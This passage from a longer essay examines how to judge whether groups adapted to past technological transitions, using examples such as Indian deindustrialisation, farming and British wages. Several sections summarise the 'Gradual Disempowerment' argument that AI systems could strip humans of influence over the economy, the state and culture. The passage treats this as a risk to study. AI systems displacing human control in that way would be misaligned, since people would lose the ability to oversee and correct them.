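A national count can also miss losses abroad. In the eighteenth century India was the world's leading exporter of cotton cloth, and European ships carried much of it to West Africa to buy captives. British factories then took over India's export markets and, from the 1810s, its home market. British exports of cotton cloth to India grew from about 60 million yards in 1830 to nearly a billion in 1870. The economic historian Paul Bairoch estimated that India's share of world manufacturing fell from about 25 per cent in 1750 to under 3 per cent in 1880.

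A falling share can overstate the damage, because Indian output could have stayed the same while Britain's soared. In *De-industrialization in Gangetic Bihar* (1976), Amiya Bagchi looked at people instead and found that the share of the region's population that depended on industry fell from 18.6 per cent around 1810 to 8.5 per cent in 1901. Critics replied that the earlier survey had counted many women who spun part-time and the later census had not. Estimates for the whole country run to several million lost jobs, mostly in hand spinning, but none is reliable because India had no general census before the 1870s.

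Machines were only one cause of the decline. David Clingingsmith and Jeffrey Williamson (2008), in *Deindustrialization in 18th and 19th Century India*, argue that it began around 1760, when the Mughal empire was breaking up and droughts made food more expensive, which raised wages and made Indian cloth less competitive. They attribute the second phase, from about 1810 to 1860, to cheap factory goods. British policy made the second phase worse. Britain had charged heavy duties on Indian cloth, while British cloth entered India almost freely, and the people who set those duties were not answerable to Indian weavers.

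In India, as in Britain, spinners and weavers fared differently. Tirthankar Roy, a historian of Indian industry, has shown that many hand-loom weavers survived by using cheap factory yarn, and that their output grew in the early twentieth century. Indian buyers got cheaper cloth, and Indian entrepreneurs opened mills from the 1850s. Hand spinners did not recover. Someone who judges the spinning machine and the power loom only by their effects on Britain would count both as successes and overlook these effects on India.

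### What an average conceals

Suppose that 100 people have the same income, that a new technology raises the income of 98 of them by 50 per cent, and that it cuts the income of the other two by 60 per cent. The average rises by

(98 × 50 − 2 × 60) / 100 = 47.8 per cent.

If everyone starts with the same income and a new technology raises most incomes by 50 per cent but cuts a few by 60 per cent, the average rises almost as much as if everyone had gained. The median, the income of the person in the middle, rises by the full 50 per cent. Even if 45 people in 100 lost 60 per cent of their income, the average would not fall and the median would still rise by 50 per cent.

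Losses affect the average even less if the losers were already poor. If the two had started with a fifth of everyone else's income, the average would rise by 49.6 per cent. The average also excludes people who die. If 90 people in 100 die and the ten survivors earn a fifth more than before, average income rises by 20 per cent.

A single verdict on a transition therefore requires a rule for combining gains and losses. Economists and philosophers have proposed several, and three of them show the range.

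Under the total-gain rule, a transition succeeds if its total gains exceed its total losses. Transformer's *History suggests the AI backlash will fail* comes close to this rule when it explains why the Luddites, the English textile workers who smashed machines in the 1810s, got so little support. Up to a million people worked in textiles, but there were never more than a few thousand active Luddites, and potential winners from industrialisation far outnumbered potential losers. This explains who won the political fight, but it shows that the outcome was good only if we also assume that the larger side's gain makes it good. The rule is simple and counts everyone, but it accepts any loss if enough other people gain a little.

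The economists Nicholas Kaldor and John Hicks suggested a different test in 1939. A change passes if the winners could fully compensate the losers and still be better off, whether or not they actually pay. In the example, each of the 98 winners would have to give up 1.2 per cent of a starting income and would still be nearly 49 per cent ahead. Kaldor thought that whether the winners should pay was a political question on which economists had no special authority.

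The power loom probably passes this test. On Allen's figures, a full-time weaver of standard printing cloth earned about £24 a year extra in the golden age. Paying that to all 240,000 weavers of 1820 would have cost just under £6 million a year, about 2 per cent of Britain's national income. By mid-century, buyers of cheap cloth had probably saved more than that, though many of them weren't British, since over half the cloth went abroad. Parliament held inquiries into the weavers' distress in the 1830s, rejected a bill to regulate their pay, and left them to manage on their own.

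Amartya Sen's objection to the test is hard to answer. If the winners compensate the losers, nobody is worse off and the test is unnecessary. If they don't, it is no comfort to the losers that the winners could have paid. The two versions of the test can also give conflicting results for the ship. Kaldor's version asks what the losers would accept as full compensation, and for death or lifelong enslavement there may be no such sum. Hicks's version asks whether the losers could have paid the winners to call the change off, and people with little that Europeans wanted to buy could not have paid much. So the same conquest can fail Kaldor's version and pass Hicks's because its victims were poor. When Britain abolished slavery in most of its empire in 1833, it paid the slaveholders £20 million in compensation and the people they had enslaved nothing.

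The third rule judges a transition by the position of the worst off. John Rawls argued in *A Theory of Justice* (1971) that inequalities are unjust unless they benefit the least advantaged members of society. He was writing about a society's basic institutions, so applying his principle to a technology stretches it. Under this rule, the transition in the example fails because the lowest income falls from 100 to 40.

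This rule is less strict than it sounds, because it protects whoever is worst off, not whoever loses most. If the two losers had started on 300 and dropped to 120 while everyone else rose from 100 to 150, the lowest income would have risen from 100 to 120, and the transition would pass even though two people had lost 60 per cent of their income. The hand-loom weavers don't fit that pattern, because they went from earning more than building labourers to earning far less. Enslaved Africans on a Caribbean plantation were plainly among the worst off people anywhere, so the ship fails the rule however much it benefited Amsterdam.

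### The case for each unit

Nations are the obvious unit for policy advice. A government can tax the winners, pay for schools and relief, and regulate how firms use a technology. As Kishtainy points out, governments now have tools for this that they lacked in the early nineteenth century. Nations also keep the statistics. The record of nations is the right one to consult when asking whether the United States will still be rich and stable in 2060.

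But nations can do well by shifting harm elsewhere, as Britain did with some of the harm from the cotton industry. Most of the peoples Europeans harmed through their use of ships had no government that could influence that use. A record made up only of nations that could set policy for a technology would leave out the people it was imposed on.

Classes and occupations are the better unit for judging who will lose from a new technology, because the skills and assets it makes worthless, such as a weaver's skill or a farmer's land, belong to particular people. In the telephone study, older operators and younger women in the same city had different outcomes from the same machine. The distribution of losses also affects politics. Transformer argues that the people most exposed in the industrial revolution had little political voice, whereas lawyers, doctors and writers who fear AI are a larger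 part of the population and have far more influence.

The weakness of this unit is that anyone compiling cases can find a group that lost if they look hard enough. "Weavers who were over 50 in 1825 and could not find other work" lost badly, but only because the description includes the result. Groups therefore have to be defined by their position before the technology arrived. The date chosen also matters, because most of the 240,000 weavers of 1820 had not been weavers in 1780, and many had joined the trade for the high pay that machine spinning created.

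The best reason for judging the species is that some losses are permanent. After the power loom, there were still people who could retrain, campaign or bring up children to do something else. If humanity died out or permanently lost control over its own future, nobody could repair the damage. Some researchers think AI could cause such a loss of control step by step as it replaces people in the economy, the state and culture, a process they call gradual disempowerment. The fate of weavers is only indirect evidence about that risk.

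Judged by whether the species survived, every past transition was a success, because otherwise no one would be here to judge it. This standard also misses any disaster short of extinction, including the deaths of roughly 55 million people in the Americas after Europeans arrived. Smaller groups can suffer permanent losses too. Moriori descendants live in New Zealand today, but their language has had no native speakers for more than a century.

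### Why the denominator changes

A base rate is the number of successes divided by the number of cases, and the choice of unit changes both. If each technology is one case, the ship, the spinning machine, the power loom and the automatic telephone exchange make four cases. All four were successes for the countries that adopted them, so the base rate is 100 per cent. If a case is a technology together with a group it affected, the same history contains many more cases.

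| Technology | Groups that gained | Groups that lost |
|---|---|---|
| Three-masted ship | Atlantic European states | Indigenous Americans; enslaved Africans |
| Spinning machines | Britain; British hand-loom weavers until 1817 | British hand spinners; Indian hand spinners |
| Power loom | Britain | British hand-loom weavers |
| Automatic telephone exchange | United States; young women who started work later | Operators already in the job |

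The table now has twelve cases, six of them successes, so the base rate is 50 per cent. This is not a reliable estimate, because the losing groups are in the table only because historians already knew they had lost, and a compiler could raise the rate again by adding the buyers of cheap cloth in France, Brazil and the United States.

To prevent this, the compiler has to choose which groups to examine before she knows the outcomes, and examine the same ones for every technology. She might choose the country that adopted it, the workers whose task it took over, the main foreign competitors, and any people it allowed others to conquer or exploit. Four technologies would give up to sixteen cases. Some would be empty, since the telephone exchange, for example, did not help anyone conquer another people. Others would be successes that a search for victims had missed, such as the Ulster linen weavers,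 who still had their trade half a century after Horrocks's loom.

The compiler must also decide how much each case counts. If every group counts once, 135,000 telephone operators count as much as 60 million Indigenous Americans. If she weights the groups by their numbers, the ship becomes a failure, because it harmed more people than lived in the states that gained from it. But the operators would barely affect the result, because they were only about one in 800 Americans in 1920. She could add a hundred ruined occupations of that size without bringing the success rate for the United States below 87 per cent.

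## What would count as having adapted?

Once a compiler has chosen her groups and decided how much each one counts, she needs a test for whether a group adapted. Anyone with the right data can apply this one:

A group adapted, by a given measure and over a given period, if that measure was no lower at the end of the period than a stated baseline.

Suppose the group is British hand-loom weavers, the outcome is their pay as a share of a building labourer's, the period is 1770 to 1850, and the baseline is the 1770 ratio of about 0.7. On Allen's figures, a weaver in 1850 earned a third of a labourer's pay or less, so by this test the weavers did not adapt. Someone who disagrees has to say which of the four choices is wrong.

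When Y is something bad, such as infant deaths, the group passes if Y ended no higher. Because the definition concerns only results, a group can pass by luck, without doing anything we would normally call adapting. It can also pass after decades of misery, because only the end of the window counts.

### Three baselines

The baseline can be the level before the transition, the earlier trend, or an estimate of what would have happened without the technology. These can differ if conditions were already changing when the technology arrived, or would have changed without it.

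Suppose a town's wages stood at 100 and were rising by 1 per cent a year when a new machine came in, and forty years later they stand at 120. The town has adapted if judged against its earlier wage level, but not if judged against the earlier trend, which would have taken wages to 149. It has also adapted if judged against a similar town nearby that never got the machine, lost its customers to places that did, and saw its wages fall to 90. If wages had instead been falling by 1 per cent a year before the machine came, the trend would have taken them to 67. A town that ended on 80 would then have adapted judged against the trend, but not against the earlier level.

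The earlier level is the easiest baseline to find, since it needs only one reliable figure, but the date matters. A baseline from the weavers' golden age would make their fall look much steeper than one from 1770. Using the trend means assuming that things would have kept changing as they were, which becomes less believable over longer periods. The third baseline, what would have happened without the technology, is the right one for crediting or blaming the technology, but it is the hardest to estimate. Feigenbaum and Gross could estimate it for telephone operators because they could compare cities that had automatic exchanges with cities still waiting for them. Nobody has such a comparison for a technology that reached everyone at once, or that changed life even for people who never adopted it.

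People who say societies adapted to steam usually mean that nobody ended up worse off than before, which is a comparison with the earlier level. A government deciding whether to speed up or slow down a technology needs the third baseline.

### Five things to measure

When people ask whether a group adapted, they are mostly asking about five outcomes: whether it survived, how well its members lived, how healthy they were, how evenly they shared what they had, and how much say they had in collective decisions.

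| Outcome variable | Main evidence | How far back it reaches |
|---|---|---|
| Survival of the group | Ancient DNA and radiocarbon dates; censuses | Tens of thousands of years; mostly the 18th or 19th century for censuses |
| Material living standards | House sizes; wages and prices; national income | Over 10,000 years; the 13th century for English wages and income, much later for most countries |
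| Health | Skeletons; registers of births and deaths | Tens of thousands of years; the 16th century for English registers |
| Distribution | House sizes; tax records | Over 10,000 years; about 1300 for some Italian towns |
| Influence over collective decisions | Settlement patterns and public buildings; election laws and experts' ratings of governments | Indirect before writing; 1789 for the longest set of ratings |

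The Varieties of Democracy project's ratings go back only to 1789. Anyone who wants to include farming, writing or iron can therefore use bones and houses for most measures, but has almost no evidence for influence.

### Farming, measure by measure

Farming is a useful test of these measures because it began long enough ago for all of them to have changed. Measured by population, it was a huge success. Rough estimates put the world's population at a few million when farming began, about 11,500 years ago, and at 200 to 300 million by 2,000 years ago, even though many of the first population booms in Europe ended in collapse.

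The hunter-gatherers whom farmers met are a separate case. Farming came to Europe largely with migrants from Anatolia, in modern Turkey, and geneticists can trace what became of the people already there. *Local ancestry inference identifies robust evidence of selection in Neolithic Europe* attributes about 80 per cent of the ancestry of Europe's mixed farming populations to the migrants and about 20 per cent to local hunter-gatherers, whose share grew as farmers absorbed more of them. *Modeling the European Neolithic expansion suggests predominant within-group mating* also finds a gradient of farmer ancestry across the continent rather than complete replacement, but concludes that people mostly had children within their own group.

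A fifth of the ancestry is hard to interpret as a measure of how hunter-gatherers fared. If farmers had outnumbered them ten to one and everyone had mixed freely, their share would have been only 9 per cent, so 20 per cent could mean that they left more descendants than their numbers would suggest. But the genomes don't show whether people joined farming villages willingly, as captives or because game had run out. Hunter-gatherers left descendants even though their way of life ended nearly everywhere in Europe, so a compiler has to decide in advance whether G refers to the lineage or the way of life. Seersholm and colleagues note that Scandinavia's farming communities later disappeared too, and people with ancestry from the Eurasian steppe took their place.

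Farming has its worst reputation for its effects on health. In the 1980s researchers began to report that early farmers were shorter than hunter-gatherers and had more signs of disease in their bones. *Evolution of Lactase Persistence* describes the usual explanations: a greater risk of famine, a narrower diet, and infections that spread in permanent settlements. *Life History Transitions at the Origins of Agriculture* cites a review that found height declined in 14 analyses from several continents, and *Ancient origins of low lean mass among South Asians* reports an estimated fall of about 9 centimetres among South Asian men.

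Height depends on genes as well as childhood conditions, and Europe's early farmers had mostly different ancestors from the hunter-gatherers before them. In *An integrative skeletal and paleogenomic analysis of stature variation*, Marciniak, Bergey and colleagues (2022) tried to separate the two influences using 167 prehistoric Europeans for whom they had both bones and DNA. They predicted each person's height from genes and compared the prediction with the skeleton. Relative to these predictions, early farmers were 3.8 centimetres shorter than hunter-gatherers. When the researchers allowed more fully for ancestry, the gap shrank to 2.8 centimetres, and chance alone would produce a gap that large about 12 per cent of the time. They had only 23 skeletons from before farming, and the genetic scores accounted for 8 per cent of the variation in height.

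Such scores have misled people before. *Polygenic adaptation on height is overestimated due to uncorrected stratification* found that score differences between ancient European populations shrank greatly when researchers calculated the scores from a more uniform British sample. Marciniak and colleagues did use data from that British source, the UK Biobank. *Effects of ancestry, agriculture, and lactase persistence on the stature* (Micó Pérez, Oliart Caravatti and colleagues, 2025), a larger study, measured the thigh bones of 659 people and found that early farmers were only modestly shorter, at least partly for genetic reasons.

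Whether a society seems to have adapted well can depend on the baseline. In *Long-term trends in human body size track regional variation in subsistence transitions*, Stock, Pomeroy and colleagues (2023) collected measurements of 3,507 skeletons from seven regions and found that in some regions people had been getting smaller before anyone farmed. In the Levant, men's height began to fall about 20,000 years ago, long before farming, and stopped falling about 9,000 years ago, around when farming was well established. Levantine farmers therefore did badly compared with people 20,000 years ago, but rather well compared with the earlier downward trend. Height in China stayed fairly stable, and in central and northern Europe people grew taller at about the time when the ability to digest milk as adults was spreading.

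Bones also give a biased sample of health, a problem that James Wood and three colleagues named the osteological paradox in 1992. Many diseases take months or years to mark a skeleton, so a marked skeleton may belong to someone strong enough to survive for a while, and an unmarked one to someone who died within days. A rise in the number of damaged skeletons could therefore mean worse health or better survival. Ancient DNA does suggest new infections. *Paleopathology Meets Public Health* reports that diseases of animal origin appear in it only from about 6,500 years ago, after people had domesticated livestock, and peak about 5,000 years ago. However, researchers have also found plague of about that age in people who did not farm.

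The fall in height may also be connected to population growth. *Multiproxy bioarchaeological data reveals interplay between growth, diet and population dynamics* finds that people in the central Mediterranean became smaller as the population grew, and suggests that mothers who had children closer together put less energy into growth. If so, the same change made farming look better when judged by survival and worse when judged by health. Where height did fall, it could take millennia to recover. *Early Life Conditions and Physiological Stress following the Transition to Farming* (Macintosh, Pinhasi and Stock, 2016) describes a gradual recovery over 6,000 years, based on 407 skeletons from central and south-eastern Europe.

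Archaeologists use house sizes to estimate how evenly wealth was distributed. They summarize the differences with the Gini coefficient, which runs from 0, when every household has the same, to nearly 1, when one household has everything. In a village where half the houses cover 40 square metres and half cover 100, the coefficient is 0.21. If the larger houses covered about 270 square metres, it would be 0.37.

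Kohler, Bogaard and colleagues (2025), in *Economic inequality is fueled by population scale, land-limited production, and settlement hierarchies*, calculated the Gini coefficient of house sizes for 1,173 sites with about 47,000 dwellings. Sites without farming averaged 0.22. In the first 1,500 years after farming became common locally, the average was 0.25, a small difference given how much sites varied. It then rose to 0.33, 0.34 and, more than 4,500 years after farming arrived, 0.37. Nearly all of the increase came from places that belonged to a hierarchy of larger and smaller settlements. Isolated hamlets stayed at about 0.25 long after they took up farming.

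So farming made large inequalities possible, but they usually took more than a thousand years, and the growth of towns and states, to appear. However, the averages draw on different parts of the world in different periods. Two-thirds of the sites in the fourth period are British, and over half of those in the last are from western Asia and Cyprus. The pattern has exceptions too. Some fishing villages on the north-west coast of North America reached 0.38 without farming, while Olynthos, a planned Greek town of the fourth century BC, scored 0.18. Ortman, Bogaard and colleagues (2025), in *Changes in agglomeration and productivity are poor predictors of inequality*, argue that house size follows a household's income more closely than its wealth and probably understates inequality.

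House sizes are also the best evidence of material living standards. The economic historian Gregory Clark argued in *A Farewell to Alms* (2007) that the average person in 1800 was no better off than the average person of 100,000 BC, because population growth had cancelled every gain. Kohler's team disputes this. They found that wealth accumulated steadily over millennia and that houses in Asia and Europe generally became larger, according to Washington State University's *New study reveals wealth inequality’s deep roots in human prehistory* (2025). But larger houses may also have held larger families or more stored grain, and a floor plan can't show whether the people inside had enough to eat. We don't know whether the first few generations of farmers lived better than the foragers before them.

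There is least evidence about how much influence people had. The anthropologist Christopher Boehm argued in *Hierarchy in the Forest* (1999) that hunter-gatherer bands kept would-be leaders in check by mocking, ignoring or expelling them. Kohler and colleagues infer that these customs stopped working as communities grew into large polities, so most people probably had less say under the first states than their distant ancestors had in bands. That change came thousands of years after farming began. Housing inequality can't be used to measure influence, because in Kohler and colleagues' data centralised government was associated with more unequal houses in Europe but less unequal ones in the first 1,500 years of farming worldwide.

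| Measure and group | Verdict against the level before farming |
|---|---|
| Survival, farming peoples overall | Adapted |
| Survival, Europe's hunter-gatherers | Did not adapt as separate peoples; descendants lived on |
| Material living standards, farmers | Unknown at first; probably adapted after several thousand years |
| Health, early farmers | Probably worse in South Asia and modestly worse in much of Europe; no clear loss in China |
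| Distribution, farming communities | Nearly unchanged for about 1,500 years, then did not adapt |
| Influence, ordinary people | Probably did not adapt once states formed |

A compiler who combines these five measures into one verdict per case will get very different results depending on the rule she uses. If a transition had an 80 per cent chance of passing each measure, and the results were independent, it would have a 33 per cent chance of passing all five and a 99.97 per cent chance of passing at least one. The gap would be smaller in practice because real measures are related, as richer people tend to be healthier. It is safer to keep five separate base rates than to blend them.

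### Why income cannot stand in for influence

Most appeals to past transitions rely on income, partly because the data are good. This may matter little for recent centuries, since the countries that grew rich mostly also gave more people the vote. But Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that growth did not automatically bring political power. Ordinary people had influence over governments, which needed them to work, pay taxes and fight, and over firms, which needed them as workers and customers. In the United States, pay for labour has stayed at around 60 per cent of national output for over a century. If AI did most of the work, Kulveit and colleagues think, states and firms would lose much of their reason to serve people's interests.

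They distinguish two outcomes. In relative disempowerment, people keep or even increase their wealth, but they control a shrinking part of the economy and take part in fewer of the decisions that shape it. In absolute disempowerment, people struggle to meet basic needs in a rich economy, for instance because AI systems outbid them for land and energy. Measuring income would reveal absolute disempowerment but not relative disempowerment. If people's total income tripled while the whole economy grew a hundredfold, with machines earning and spending the rest, people would seem to have adapted well by income, yet their share of the economy would have fallen from 100 per cent to 3.

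Kulveit and colleagues apply the same distinction to culture and the state. In culture, they point to the Indigenous peoples of North America, whose artists have better tools and wider audiences than ever, while their cultures remain marginal within the modern states around them. They also fear that states may keep holding elections while officials rely on AI to draft, interpret and enforce the law.

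Pay has risen before without political rights becoming more equal. From 1849 to 1918, Prussian law sorted voters into three classes by the tax they paid, and each class chose a third of the electors. In 1908 the top class held about 4 per cent of the voters and the bottom class 82 per cent, so a vote in the top class counted for about twenty times as much as one in the bottom class. German workers' real wages rose considerably over those decades, but the system stayed in place.

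Black Americans in the South lost rights while their incomes grew. The economic historian Robert Higgs estimated that Black income per head in the United States more than doubled between the late 1860s and 1900, from a very low starting point. In Louisiana, registered Black voters fell from about 130,000 in 1896 to about 1,300 in 1904, after the state adopted a new constitution. Russians, by contrast, gained competitive elections in the 1990s while output per head fell by roughly 40 per cent.

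Kulveit and colleagues give more weight to rentier states, which live on revenue such as oil money and so depend less on taxpayers. Qatar's citizens are among the richest people in the world but have little power to replace their government. Political scientists dispute how generally oil wealth weakens democracy. Michael Ross found in *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* (2001) that oil exporters tended to be less democratic. Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo followed countries over a much longer period in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (2011) and found that oil generally did not make them more authoritarian.

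South Korea is the hopeful case. Income per head rose about fivefold between the military coup of 1961 and the return of direct presidential elections in 1987. Kulveit and colleagues explain that an autocracy that needs educated workers has to invest in its citizens, who eventually become able to demand a say in government. If that explanation is right, Korea is poor evidence of how citizens would fare in a state that doesn't need workers.

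Influence belongs among the measures both for its own sake and because losing it makes later losses in the other four more likely. Someone could object that a comfortable life without influence is still a good one, and Kulveit and colleagues themselves say of culture that relative disempowerment is not obviously bad. But people without influence keep their comforts only as long as somebody else allows it. The gains of Black Southerners, for example, were insecure partly because they could no longer vote out the sheriffs and school boards who mistreated them.

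### When the standard changes

A baseline also assumes that people at the start and end of the window would agree on what counts as a loss. The blogger algon33, in *the doomers were right* (2025), points out that many ridiculed warnings about new technology came true. Machines put textile workers out of work, coffee houses fostered revolutions, and books weakened the habit of memorising long poems. Later generations stopped counting some of these changes as losses. He says the same of warnings about divorce and sexuality, and that the people who gave them would see present-day society as proof that they were right.

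The example of memory has some evidence behind it. In Plato's *Phaedrus*, Socrates tells of an Egyptian king who feared that writing would make people forgetful. In the 1930s the American scholars Milman Parry and Albert Lord recorded singers in Yugoslavia who could perform epics thousands of lines long without a text. Lord reported in *The Singer of Tales* (1960) that singers tended to lose the art once they came to think of a song as having fixed words. Few people now would give up reading to get it back. (The essay's claim that television and the internet destroyed people's ability to read complex works is less secure.)

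Jason Feifer, who has spent years collecting old warnings about new technology, concludes in *Why we should embrace new technology* that the effects of innovations are "almost never as bad as predicted". But he judges those effects by the standards of people who grew up with the innovations. The transitions partly shaped those standards, so his tally would look favourable even if some of the losses were large.

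There are still good reasons to trust later generations' judgment of a transition. They know what happened, while the people who warned against it were comparing their own lives with a guess. Moral standards can also improve. Slaveholders counted abolition as a ruinous loss, and we are right not to count it. But later generations usually know only life after the transition. John Stuart Mill argued in *Utilitarianism* (1863) that the best judges of two pleasures are people who have experienced both, and the grandchildren of a hunter-gatherer who moved into a farming village had experienced only village life. The philosopher Jon Elster has described how people come to want only what they can get, which would make almost any transition look acceptable after enough time.

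Kulveit and colleagues accept that culture shapes what people want, but still think it possible to compare how well people fare under different cultures. This is fairly easy for some measures, such as child mortality, since parents in every period have grieved for dead children. For other measures, someone compiling cases can give most weight to the accounts of people who lived both before and after the change, provided that they could speak freely and that the accounts don't come only from those who gained. People who lived through the same change could fare differently. A historian of early telegraph and telephone networks says in Georgia Tech's *Fears, Promises, and Emerging Tech* (2024) that some people grew rich from the wires and others died putting them up.

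Where the two generations still disagree about a case, the compiler can score it by both standards. If later generations would call 16 of 20 transitions successes, and people living at the start would have rejected 5 of those 16, the base rate of success is 80 per cent by the later standard and 55 per cent by the earlier one.

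## How long must one wait before giving a verdict?

Any verdict on a transition depends on its time window, the years between the start date we choose and the date when we judge the outcome. In *The Condition of the Working Class in England* (1845), Friedrich Engels reported that manufacturers were growing rich while their workers gained almost nothing. Forty years later he granted that factory workers and members of the big trade unions were living much better, though he thought most other workers were as poor as ever. Both accounts may have been roughly right when he wrote them. British industrialisation best shows how much the window matters, because economic historians have measured it over a long period and still disagree about the results.

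### Engels' pause

Allen (2009), in *Engels' pause*, named the decades of slow wage growth in industrialising Britain after Friedrich Engels. Between 1780 and 1840, output per worker rose by 46 per cent, but the average real wage (pay adjusted for prices) rose by only 12 per cent. Over the next sixty years, output per worker rose by 90 per cent and the real wage by 123 per cent. The worst stretch was from 1800 to 1830, when output per worker grew by 0.63 per cent a year and the real wage did not grow at all. Labour's share of national income fell from about 60 per cent in the late eighteenth century to about half in the middle of the nineteenth, and returned to its earlier level around 1900.

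Allen explains the pause with a model of the whole economy. New inventions raised what a worker could produce, but only if somebody paid for the machines and for the houses and streets of the growing towns. Employers could rarely make up for a lack of capital by hiring more people. Allen puts the elasticity of substitution at about 0.2, so if wages rose by 10 per cent relative to the cost of capital, employers would use only about 2 per cent more capital per worker. When invention sped up after 1800, capital became scarce and the profit rate climbed from about 10 per cent to over 20. Workers on average saved nothing, so investment was funded from profits and rents. By the middle of the century, those savings had built enough capital to match the new technology, and wages then grew with output.

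Allen fitted the model to how workers, landlords and capitalists divided national income in 1770 and 1860. The model also reproduces the timing of the changes in between, which is some evidence in its favour. In a simulation without population growth, the pause disappears because capitalists no longer have to equip a fast-growing workforce. So if Allen is right, the length of the pause depended on how much British capitalists saved and how quickly the population grew, and it could be much shorter or longer in other countries or with other technologies.

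### The quarrel over wages

Allen's 12 per cent comes from a wage index by the economic historian Charles Feinstein. Crafts (2020), in *Slow Real Wage Growth During the Industrial Revolution*, redid the calculation with newer estimates of national output. He found that Allen's method gives a rise in output per worker of 39 per cent, not 46, and that Allen's own revision of the wage index gives 18 per cent, not 12. Gregory Clark, using a new price index, and Humphries and Weisdorf (2018), using 6,800 payments to men hired by the year in *Unreal wages?*, find much larger gains in pay.

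| Estimate | Rise between 1780 and 1840 |
|---|---|
| Real pay, Feinstein | 12% |
| Real pay, Allen's revision | 18% |
| Real pay, Humphries and Weisdorf | 35% |
| Real pay, Clark | 46.5% |
| Output per worker, as Crafts reports it | 38% |

In Clark's figures, pay rose faster than output, so there was no lag to explain. Allen replies that some of Clark's price series are worse than the ones they replaced, and that Clark's estimate of national income relies on rents for new lettings, which rose ahead of ordinary rents during the inflation of the Napoleonic Wars. He adds that even Clark's index shows a pause, though a milder one. Crafts sees no good reason to prefer either Clark's wage figures or those of Humphries and Weisdorf.

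Humphries and Weisdorf have a good point about method, though. Most earlier researchers multiplied a day's wage by 250 working days a year for every century. By comparing daily with yearly pay, Humphries and Weisdorf infer that labourers worked fewer than 150 days a year in the Middle Ages and well over 300 during the Industrial Revolution. Their series therefore shows incomes rising from the late sixteenth century onwards. Part of that gain came from working more days, which a worker might not count as a gain. If incomes had been growing for two hundred years before the first cotton mill, the earlier trend is a much more demanding baseline than the level of 1770. Most of Humphries and Weisdorf's evidence comes from farms, and they had to estimate the value of the food and lodging that workers received.

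Crafts makes a different objection, that Allen used the wrong price index for part of his argument. Workers spent most of their money on food and rent, which had not become much cheaper, while their employers sold cloth and other manufactures whose prices were falling fast. Wages could therefore rise much more relative to the price of cloth than relative to the price of bread. Measured against the prices of what Britain produced, wages in 1850 were 65 per cent higher than in 1780, and output per worker was 54 per cent higher. On this measure labour's share of national income did not fall in the first half of the nineteenth century. Profits rose from 17 per cent of national income in 1770 to 31 per cent in 1860, but mostly because landlords' share fell.

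Crafts and Allen are partly answering different questions. Adjusting pay for the cost of living shows whether workers lived better, while adjusting it for the prices of what Britain produced shows whether mill owners took the workers' share. With the cost-of-living adjustment, Crafts too finds that pay fell behind output after 1820. In all four estimates of real pay, the average worker was no worse off in 1840 than in 1780, but pay had risen by less than half after sixty years of famous inventions.

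Crafts also thinks that a small rise was a fairly good result. Britain's population grew by 1.13 per cent a year between 1770 and 1820, more than twice the rate that the older economy could have supported without wages falling. Judging by the past, the extra people would have cut real wages by about a quarter, but real wages rose by nearly 12 per cent. So workers did well even during the pause, compared with what would probably have happened without industrialisation. This comparison assumes that the population would have grown as fast without the new industries, which is doubtful, since work in them let some couples marry earlier.

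### Heights and lifespans

Wages leave out living conditions, and the health record is worse. The Bank of England's *How does technological progress impact work* gives figures from work by the historian Robert Woods for life expectancy at birth in England and Wales. It was 39.0 years in the 1750s, 41.1 in the 1810s and 41.2 in the 1860s, so it barely changed in the half-century when steam spread. Yet between the 1810s and the 1860s it rose in London, the large towns, the small towns and the countryside, where it rose by over three years. The national average stayed flat because so many people moved from the countryside, where life expectancy was 43 years or more, to large towns, where it was about 33. Manchester alone grew from 75,000 people in 1801 to 351,000 in 1871.

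Life expectancy in large towns was 32.5 years in the 1810s and 33.0 in the 1860s, so a researcher who compared only those two decades would miss the crisis in between. Simon Szreter and Graham Mooney estimated in 1998 that life expectancy in the biggest provincial cities fell from about 35 years in the 1820s to about 29 in the 1830s, as people crowded into streets without sewers or clean water.

Heights give a similar picture. *Height, Health and History* (1990), by Roderick Floud, Kenneth Wachter and Annabel Gregory, used the records of military recruits and found that working-class men born up to about the 1820s were getting taller, that those born over the next few decades were shorter, and that heights then recovered. Francesco Cinnirella reworked the records in 2008 and found a decline over most of the period from 1740 to 1865. But the recruits were volunteers, and Howard Bodenhorn,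 Timothy Guinnane and Thomas Mroz pointed out in 2017 that tall and healthy men have less reason to enlist when civilian jobs improve, so recruits can get shorter while the population is doing better. Heights are therefore weaker evidence for a decline than the deaths in the cities.

### Four end dates

The table below shows the outcome at four dates. The figures for pay and output come from compounding Allen's growth rates from 1770, the year after Richard Arkwright patented his spinning machine and James Watt his steam engine. Those rates end in 1900, so the last row uses 1900 levels. Real wages rose little between then and the First World War.

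| Window ends | Was pay above its 1770 level? | Had pay kept up with output per worker? | Were people living longer? | Could more men vote? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| About 1810 | Yes, by 12% | Nearly; output was up 15% | Yes, by about two years | No, perhaps one in eight |
| About 1840 | Yes, by 22% | No; output was up 46% | Not in the big cities | Slightly, about one in five |
| About 1870 | Yes, by 70% | No; output was up 102% | Hardly any longer than in 1810 | Yes, about one in three |
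| 1914 | Yes, by about 175% | Yes; output was up about 175% | Yes, to over 50 years | Yes, about six in ten |

The verdict on industrialisation depends on the date and measure chosen. It can be called a failure based on conditions in cities in 1840, or a success based on any measure in the table by 1914. Judged against its 1770 level, pay passes at every date. But these are averages for the whole workforce, and by the later dates the hand-loom weavers' trade had gone.

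The start date matters too. Compounding Allen's rates gives a 27 per cent rise in pay from 1760 to 1840, but 9 per cent from 1800 to 1840. *Capital Accumulation, Technological Change, and the Distribution of Income* (Allen, 2005), an earlier version of his argument, covers 1800 to 1840 and finds that output per worker rose by 37 per cent while wages stagnated. That period leaves out the growth in pay before 1800 and the recovery after 1840.

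### Did Parliament adapt to the machines?

Pay and health partly depended on laws, and Parliament was slow to pass them. Arkwright opened his first water-powered mill at Cromford in 1771. Acts of 1802 and 1819 limited children's hours in cotton mills, but hardly anyone enforced them. The Factory Act of 1833 banned children under nine from most textile mills, limited those under thirteen to nine hours a day and sent four inspectors round the country. Parliament set a ten-hour day for women and teenagers in textile mills in 1847 and extended factory regulation to most other industries in 1867. If these laws count as part of how Britain adapted, adaptation took about sixty years to begin and nearly a century to cover most factories.

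The factory acts were clearly a response to factories, but their supporters' motives were not always charitable. Evangelicals and Tory landowners campaigned for them alongside the workers, and some of the landowners enjoyed embarrassing the mill owners. The economist Howard Marvel argued in 1977 that the 1833 act helped the big steam-powered mills by hurting their water-powered competitors, which needed to run long hours when the river was high to make up for days when it was low.

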